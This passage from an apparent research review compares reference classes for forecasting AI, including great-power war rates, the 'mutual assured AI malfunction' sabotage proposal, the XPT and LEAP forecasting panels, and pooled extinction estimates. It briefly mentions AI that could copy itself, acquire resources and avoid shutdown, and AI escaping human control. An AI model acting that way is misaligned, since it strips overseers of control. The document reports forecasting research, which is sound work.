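| Two great-power wars a century, at constant risk | 2.0% | 40% |
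| 73 years of peace, Laplace's rule | 1.3% | 25% |
| 73 years of peace, first-trial probability of 2% | 0.8% | 17% |
| Allison's two rivalries since 1945, Laplace's rule, over 50 years | 0.6% | 13% |

The first and last rows are about the United States and China, and the others cover all pairs of great powers. The gap between Allison's 50% and the 25% from Laplace's rule is therefore wider than it looks.

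People disagree about whether the long peace reflects a real change. In *Only the Dead*, Bear Braumoeller found no steady decline since 1800 in how often states use force against each other, after adjusting for the number of pairs of states that could plausibly fight. By his measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars. If great powers fight about twice a century on average, there is a 23% chance of going 73 years without such a war.

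But the rate of two a century counts only the larger wars. The standard list, from the Correlates of War project, has ten wars between major powers from 1816 to 1953, including short ones such as Prussia's war with Austria in 1866. At that rate, the chance of 73 years without such a war is below 1%. Wars come in clusters, which makes long gaps more likely than this calculation implies, but the longest earlier gap on the list was about half as long. The risk has probably fallen, and nuclear weapons are the most plausible reason. Using the higher rate as the first-trial probability gives a 23% chance of a war between major powers over 25 years, so estimates that take the long peace into account stay between about 17% and 25% however many earlier wars are counted.

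### Whether AI would cause such a shift

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that new technologies have changed the ranking of states slowly. The countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and often they had not led in inventing it. Germany was ahead in chemicals before 1914, but the United States trained more ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools across more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, which made better use of computers. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) similarly describes AI competition as a marathon of adoption.

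If Ding is right, neither country will face a moment when it must attack or lose for good. But like other forecasts based on electricity, his theory would be a poor guide to AI that could itself do the work of adoption.

Even a large economic lead might not threaten a nuclear power's survival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views of the danger, and James Fearon's chapter is the most reassuring. Before 1945, he writes, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has a population 7% the size of America's and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

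To change this, AI would have to let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. If it took 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9% reliable, they would all work only 37% of the time. The other side could also add decoys, disconnect its systems from networks, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

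Fearon's argument depends on leaders seeing this too. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that a state might attack because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes how this could happen if a government expects to lose its nuclear deterrent and gambles that a limited attack on AI facilities would not escalate.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for RAND and judged war to be unlikely. They thought a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, draws the awkward implication that convincing leaders of AI's power could make war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that many policymakers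 will dismiss the threat as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent than Allison's wars. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, even though China had no bomb yet. This record suggests that a direct attack on American or Chinese AI projects is unlikely, though not unthinkable. In 2025 Ukraine struck airfields that housed Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

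### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attacks on AI projects could keep the peace. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear stand-off. Any state that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence would expect them to disable its project before it succeeded. The three believe this is already the default because AI projects are easy to damage.

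A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt training data or model weights, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to prevent uncontrolled escalation by agreeing on what each step means, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services.

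Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. Without nuclear weapons, he argues, neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland. He thinks progress will probably come in many small steps, leaving no clear moment to attack, and that each side would watch the other with near paranoia. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM requires. Mazarr's most telling point is that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

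Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that bombing is a last resort and that hacking would usually be enough. The threat of hacking is more believable but deters less, because a government that doesn't know why its training run failed will try again, and one that does know will improve its security. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of how rivals might delay each other than as a reason to expect them to stop.

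Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while spreading out and protecting their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making AI infrastructure resilient. This approach is closer to how nuclear deterrence worked, but it gives up MAIM's main attraction, that the threat of sabotage might also stop a reckless project.

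### From war to catastrophe

The 17% to 25% forecast covers war between any great powers for any reason, so most of that risk would remain if nobody were building AI. A forecaster estimating AI's contribution needs only the risk that AI adds. If AI doubled an annual risk of 0.8% for five of the 25 years, it would add about three percentage points to the 25-year total.

Most such wars would also fall far short of causing human extinction. A naval battle over Taiwan that killed 1,000 people would meet Allison's definition. The worst could still be terrible, because a few wars account for most war deaths, and Braumoeller found no sign that wars have become less deadly once they start. Non-great-power conflicts may matter as well. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) note in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that research on AI and war has almost ignored these conflicts, and they examine whether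 such conflicts could draw in the great powers.

The record of past wars provides no estimate of how likely AI is to escape human control, because the weapons stayed under human command in all 16 of Allison's rivalries. Rivalry could still raise that risk, since a government afraid of losing might accept dangers it would otherwise refuse. Hendrycks and his co-authors think officials might tolerate a chance above 10% of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

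## The classes that forecasters chose in tournaments and panels

Most of the classes so far came from one or two authors who picked a set of cases and worked out what it implied. Tournaments and expert panels show which cases people use when they have to make numerical forecasts about AI and defend them to others. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats to humanity, about 30 of whom specialized in AI.

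### How the tournament worked

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages of forecasting. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then worked in teams that mixed the two, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for good written rationales.

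The organisers could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that ran past 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions scored highest. If everyone else is honest and well informed, the best way to predict their answers is to think hard about the question, but a participant can also score highly just by knowing the group well.

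High scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. This is only weak evidence that 3% is too high, because the top fifth was five people. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

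The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
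| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the medians, which is a rough method, suggests they saw about a one-in-six chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with one in fifty for a nuclear catastrophe. They evidently didn't regard AI as just another weapon. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

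Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Seven of 163 forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts may have been more worried than AI researchers in general. Of all the experts in the tournament, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat.

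### The classes in the written rationales

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar groups those arguments by topic, such as whether advanced AI will arrive and whether it could kill everyone. Sorting them by the past cases they rely on produces different groups.

Forecasters who expected slow progress often relied on AI's track record. One team wrote that AI "has missed forecast attainment points before", and another cited Kurzweil's bold predictions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

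Forecasters with low estimates of harm cited past episodes of mass death. Neither the Second World War nor the 1918 influenza killed 10% of humanity, and nothing in recorded history has come close to killing everyone. One team thought extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". None of those disasters involved an agent more capable than people, so this class has the same weakness as the natural risks that Freitas-Groff collected.

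Teams also argued, partly from logistics and partly from past cases, that killing everyone would be hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes, which is twice the 5,000 survivors needed for an outcome not to count as extinction. One team compared humans with raccoons, which people have never tried to exterminate because raccoons are no threat. This comparison uses the species class again, but to support a low estimate. The argument works well against extinction as the tournament defined it, but it doesn't show that people would keep control of their future, and it does little to rule out the deaths of 10% of humanity.

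On the other side, the main class was the growth of computing. One team's higher forecasts relied on "continuing exponential growth in computing power over the next century". Another team looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years, the same span as 2022 to 2100. Doubling every two years for 78 years gives growth of about 500 billion times. These forecasters thought even a fraction of that growth would be enough for very powerful AI.

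Both sides could cite missed forecasts, since old predictions of human-level AI had set dates that were too early, while recent predictions of test scores had underestimated progress. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several tests, including MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first year's results were far above what most of those forecasters had expected. At least one XPT team mentioned this. For questions about test scores a few years ahead, these recent misses were a much closer match than predictions from the 1960s.

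### How much of the gap is about arrival

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. The answers help to separate participants' views on whether AGI will arrive from their views on the harm it could cause.

| Median among those who answered | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
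|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 raises both groups' estimates but leaves them a factor of six apart, down from nine. Disagreement about arrival therefore explains just under a fifth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the second row by the third gives 0.13% for superforecasters and 1.2% for experts, which also differ by a factor of about nine.

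The largest identifiable part of the disagreement between superforecasters and experts is about how quickly disaster would follow AGI. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 removes more than half of the remaining gap between their forecasts. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters expected two thirds of the risk up to 2200 to fall after 2100, while experts expected a seventh.

The forecasts of AI's arrival were not very consistent. Superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. That milestone required one system to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. Superforecasters also gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists. These figures fit with a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 only if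 the test for that forecast, replacing human labour, is much harder than the other two.

Some answers can't be reconciled. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some forecasters must have contradicted themselves. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

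Hadshar also put superforecasters' predictions for computing prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's biological anchors model. The resulting median date for transformative AI was about 2080, four decades later than Cotra's 2022 estimate. Effective compute then grew much faster than even Cotra had assumed in 2020, which suggests that the superforecasters underestimated these trends.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

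Hardly anyone changed their views during four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, because nobody would find out for decades whether they were wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. People who are sure that nothing will happen face the same temptation, since their forecasts won't be tested for decades either.

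Scott Alexander's simpler explanation was that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had dozens of other questions to answer. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022".

The institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the concerned participants were AI safety researchers or people who worked closely on the subject, and the search for them started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Because the organisers chose people for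 their disagreement, the study is useful for what it found about the causes of the gap, but the size of the gap doesn't measure opinion in general.

Lack of time and misunderstanding explain little of the disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view, which both groups learned to do well. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had come to better understand the base rate of extinctions among other animals.

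Events before 2030 probably won't settle the disagreement either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The crux that would most narrow the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by the end of 2030, that AI could copy itself without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Even this would do little to narrow the disagreement between one pair of participants. The sceptic, whom the report calls Blake, put the risk at 0.2%, and the concerned participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. Yael would go up to 30.5% if an evaluator found these abilities and down to 19.4% if not, while Blake would hardly move in either case. When the two results are weighted by how likely the pair thought them, the expected gap shrinks by only about 5%.

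The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found such abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening. The sceptics generally wanted a demonstration of danger, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

Differences over whether powerful AI will arrive explain even less of the disagreement here than in the XPT. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

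The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The longer period and the broader list of harms both narrow the gap, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. When the organisers asked about the deaths of more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was still 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The groups therefore disagree about much more than whether a few thousand people would survive.

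The two groups reached these numbers from different reference classes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. The sceptics therefore needed strong evidence to predict extinction within 80 years, and the concerned group needed strong evidence to rule it out. Neither group found such evidence in the other's arguments.

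Group loyalty may also play a part. One of the most informative cruxes for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes position has probably learned something, but it makes the 11 forecasts on each side less independent than they look.

### What the results had shown by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The biggest surprise was that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students, in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

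| Result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Better language models decided all four questions, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four. If they are counted as one, the averages favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 2.5 to 1. If the four questions were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

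The review does not match these errors to particular arguments, but the rationales make the likely connection fairly clear. AI's history of missed dates and the suspicion of hype led people to expect slow progress, which was wrong on these questions. The growth of computing and the recent run of underestimates correctly suggested faster progress.

The same participants were far too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Using heavily promoted technologies that fell short as the reference class would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

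Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, beat the typical individual across the 38 questions. That supports using trend lines, but the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

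These results do not show which group is right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The results test the classes that people used to predict progress, but not the arguments from the lack of past extinctions or the difficulty of killing everyone, which would fit the evidence up to 2025 equally well whether the risk by 2100 were 0.38% or 3%. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts 9%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, so that question will further test forecasts of when AGI arrives.

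### Later panels and surveys of researchers

Since June 2025, the institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panel members give each question much less time than participants in the 2023 study did. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

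*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here means commercially available AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The milestone counts as reached when most of the panel agrees that such AI exists.

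Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the dates later. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

Even so, superforecasters now give AGI about a 40% chance by 2047, whereas in 2022 they gave it a 13% chance by 2070. Part of the change comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which doesn't require physical work. But superforecasters, who used to expect AGI later than experts did, now expect it slightly sooner.

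The panel may still be underestimating the pace. Its experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes at that success rate. If this 80% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizon has, it will be about 14 hours by the end of the year.

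Surveys of AI researchers show a similar shift. Katja Grace and her colleagues have asked several times when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the survey they published in 2017, researchers gave this an even chance by 2061. The date had barely moved by the summer of 2022, but in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave an even chance by 2047. They gave an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116, and Sarma and colleagues cite this 69-year gap. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Perhaps researchers associate "task" with test scores, which have risen quickly, and "occupation" with workplaces, which change slowly.

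LEAP also comes close to asking its members for a reference class. Members estimate how large AI's impact will be by 2040 by dividing their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the level of the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave nearly the same figures. In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, as most likely. Nine months later, they most often chose the level of electricity.

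These answers are hard to reconcile with the panel's dates. Experts gave a combined 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, and a majority might be slow to agree. Some experts may also expect AI to transform the world before it can do every desk job, as Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI allows.

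## Why the classes give different answers

Forecasters get very different numbers from these classes. For harm alone, the numbers run from 0.005% to 47%.

| Class | Question | Headline number | Time span | Does it assume AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past transitions to faster growth | Impact | World output doubles about every two weeks | After the next transition | No |
| Growth theory, with AI as labour | Impact | 30% chance of explosive growth | By 2100 | No, it includes the chance of arrival |
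| Steam, electricity and computers | Impact | 0.8 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth a year | About a decade | No |
| Trends in computing | Arrival | AGI in about 2030 | Median date | No |
| Ambitious research goals | Arrival | 20% chance of AGI | By 2100 | No |
| Heavily promoted technologies | Arrival and impact | 20% to 70% become lasting successes | No limit | No |
| A more capable species | Harm | 6.7% chance of extinction | 50 years | Yes |
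| Feared inventions | Harm | 0.6% to 6.3% chance of extinction | 50 years | Yes |
| Threats that scientists have measured | Harm | 0.005% chance of extinction | 50 years | Yes, when applied to AI |
| Nuclear weapons | Harm | 47% chance of use in war | 2027 to 2100 | No |
| Wars between great powers | Harm | 17% to 25% chance of war | 25 years | No |

### Different events and different conditions

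Much of the spread comes from comparing different events. The 47% is the chance of any nuclear use in war. A 1-in-2-million annual risk of extinction or permanent collapse from nuclear war comes to about 0.004% over the same 74 years, almost 13,000 times less.

The last column matters too, because a risk that assumes AGI still has to be multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives:

**total risk = chance of AGI by 2070 × chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070**

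Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction if it arrived by 2070. One gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by then, which is close to what the experts on the LEAP panel expect. The other gives it a 6% chance, which is low but not extreme, since Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) reports Davidson's range for 2060 as 3% to 25%.

| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Total |
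|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.6% |

The two forecasters differ tenfold on the total, although they agree about the danger. The opposite happens in the last row, where someone who thinks AGI is likely but fairly safe gets the same 0.6% as someone who thinks it is dangerous but unlikely. If AGI arrived tomorrow, their estimates would become 1% and 10%.

The condition is easy to miss. Freitas-Groff's summary describes his results as risks "by 2070", but his calculations cover the first 50 years after superhuman AI exists. If it arrived in 2050, those years would run to 2100. Clearing up this kind of confusion still leaves most of the disagreement. In the XPT, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed by a factor of six when both groups assumed AGI by 2070.

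### Denominators and clocks

The choice of denominator can change an estimate more than any other decision. Freitas-Groff's figure for the megafauna falls from 50% to 0.11% when he averages over all primates instead of using humans alone. One of his reasons for using all primates is that there are roughly as many primate species as there are animal species with brains as large for their bodies as a gorilla's or a whale's.

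His data on AI accidents have the same problem. He looked for "critical" incidents, in which an AI system killed or nearly killed many people or caused serious disruption on a national or global scale. About one in nine major AI companies had been involved in one, or 11%. Among all AI companies since 1982 the share was 0.034%, more than 300 times lower. But for some catastrophes it would be enough for a single company to fail. If nine companies each have an independent one in nine chance of a critical incident, the chance that at least one has an incident is:

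**1 − (8/9)^9 = 65%**

Freitas-Groff's estimate of extinction risk rose by a factor of ten to a hundred when he treated each company, patent or publication as a separate source of danger. He calls it unrealistic to assume that these risks are independent, and it probably is, because AI companies use similar methods and learn from each other's accidents. But the calculation shows how low risks from individual systems can add up to a high risk for the world.

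The estimates also depend on the time span. Freitas-Groff's average for the species class is 1.6% for the first ten years of superhuman AI, 6.7% for the first 50 and 8.9% with no time limit. Each figure averages the estimates from his two clocks. For the first 50 years, the megafauna estimate is zero on the biological clock and 50% on the computational one.

For measured threats, the estimate depends on whether the forecaster calculates risk over a period of time or per event. The average risk is 0.005% over 50 years but 0.12% per event, more than 20 times as high, because events such as large asteroid impacts are rare. The invention of superhuman AI would be a single event, so Freitas-Groff thinks the per-event figure becomes more suitable as the share of AI's danger that comes soon after its invention increases.

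### Priors and independent cases

When an outcome has never occurred, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Given the same record of seven feared inventions and no extinctions, Laplace's rule gives an 11% chance that the next such invention ends humanity, Freitas-Groff's prior gives 6%, and a forecaster who started at 1% would now be at 0.13%. The effect is smaller for the arrival of AGI, where replacing Laplace's rule with Davidson's preferred prior lowers the chance that it arrives by 2036 from 12% to 2.6%.

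A large number of cases doesn't help much if they all have the same cause. Suppose 100 species of large animals had each met a different newcomer and 50 had died out. The extinction rate would then almost certainly be between 40% and 60%. In reality, the large animals all met the same newcomer, humans. If we treat humans as one newcomer that caused mass extinction, and start from Laplace's assumption that every rate is equally likely, the chance that another newcomer does the same could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. Hanson's growth modes have the same weakness because they include only two economic transitions to learn from.

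### Freitas-Groff's pooled estimate

Freitas-Groff combined his classes into a single estimate for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. He gave the most weight to species, less to measured threats, and far less to everything else.

| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable species | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Measured threats | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Feared inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
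| AI incidents | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The two pooled results differ by a factor of more than a hundred. To see why, take only species and measured threats and give them equal weight:

1. The arithmetic mean of 6.69% and 0.0054% is 3.3%. It would hardly change if the measured threats posed no risk at all.
2. The geometric mean of the same two numbers is 0.19%, because a very low number pulls it down as strongly as a high one pulls it up.
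3. Each class also contains very different estimates, so its own geometric mean is lower too. The geometric mean of 0.524% and 0.00037% is 0.014%.

The gap therefore opens twice, by a factor of about 18 between the classes and about 14 within them.

As within the species class, the arithmetic mean is the better summary if the weights represent how likely each class is to be the right guide. But the pooled 3.75% is then mostly the species estimate multiplied by its weight, so pooling adds little independent support. A forecaster who rejects the comparison with species would get a much lower number.

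Freitas-Groff thinks AI incidents and product defects are the least informative classes. For AI incidents, he fitted standard statistical distributions to the number of people each incident had killed, then extrapolated to estimate the yearly chance of one that kills 8 billion. Normal distributions gave a chance of zero, while a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare but enormous events, gave up to 1 in 10,000. None of the distributions passed a test of fit, which is unsurprising because at most a few dozen AI incidents had killed anyone. The class is attractive because it contains real AI systems, but it has almost no data about the kind of failure he was trying to predict.

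There is plenty of data on product defects, but they have no clear equivalent of an AI catastrophe. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, and 1.35% of new drugs leave the market because of a safety problem. The estimated chance of dying from meat that should have been recalled is only about 1 in 5 billion. Recalls also become more common when a society cares more about safety, so a high recall rate can be a good sign. The car figure would be relevant only if any serious defect in a superhuman AI led to disaster.

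His estimates for control of resources are much higher, with an arithmetic mean of 15.7% over 50 years, about four times the figure for extinction. The size of the gap surprised him. He drew on how much governments and corporations already control, the fact that inventions have sometimes transformed the world, and a 2017 McKinsey study, which he extrapolated to estimate how much of the economy AI might run. He also warns that people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out, and thinks this could be about ten times as likely as extinction.

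The 25.8% geometric mean he reports for resources is probably a mistake. AI's share after 50 years should fall between his equivalent figures for ten years (0.8%) and for no time limit (3.3%). Giving species a third of the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other three classes produces about 2.6%.

### Reference class tennis

Averaging across classes still requires choosing which ones to include. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* calls this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Hanson compares AI with farming and industry and expects faster growth across the whole economy. The LessWrong author who compared it with failed prophecies expects little to happen. If Yudkowsky had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expected things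 to continue roughly as before would look "pathetically overconservative".

Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI belonged with the cases it turned out to resemble. Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't help anyone choose a reference class beforehand.

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that every comparison ignores some details, and that a useful one keeps the details that matter for its purpose. A hammer's weight and volume matter when judging how hard it is to carry, while its length and conductivity matter when judging whether it is safe to hold up in a thunderstorm. For the effects of AI on growth, Hanson wanted to use concepts from economics that thousands of researchers had tested over decades. He rejects the idea that he chose farming and industry for a superficial likeness.

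Hanson called his rule "test near, apply far". When companies ask him whether prediction markets can forecast the distant future, he says yes, but tells them to test the markets on many questions that can be answered quickly. His *Vet Abstractions* criticises discussions of AI risk mainly for lacking such tests. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he had also argued that a crude outside view usually beats a detailed inside view, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgement.

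In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that anyone who puts such different events in a single class has almost reached their conclusion. He preferred to reason from causes. We could predict that hemlock would kill Socrates because it had killed other people. But someone who knew how the poison stops nerves from controlling muscles could predict his death even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

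Yudkowsky also gave an example in which the growth record seems to leave out something important. If the next big innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he thought the economy's doubling time might fall to about seven years. If it were AI that could redesign itself, he expected growth much faster than a doubling every month. Hanson's method gives the same forecast in both cases. Hanson replied that his estimate covered whatever innovation came next, and that particular innovations could produce different rates. This is a good defence of the original forecast, but it also means that forecasting AI in particular requires more than the growth record.

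The best argument for Hanson's side is that Yudkowsky's theory fits the past poorly. Yudkowsky attributes the biggest accelerations to changes in how new designs are produced, such as the move from natural selection to human thought. Hanson pointed out that human culture should then have caused a much larger jump in growth than farming or industry did. In his data, the three steps halved the doubling time 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 times. Yudkowsky would say that we should compare design effort with the quality of the resulting designs, rather than growth rates. That may be right in principle, but he had no data for that comparison.

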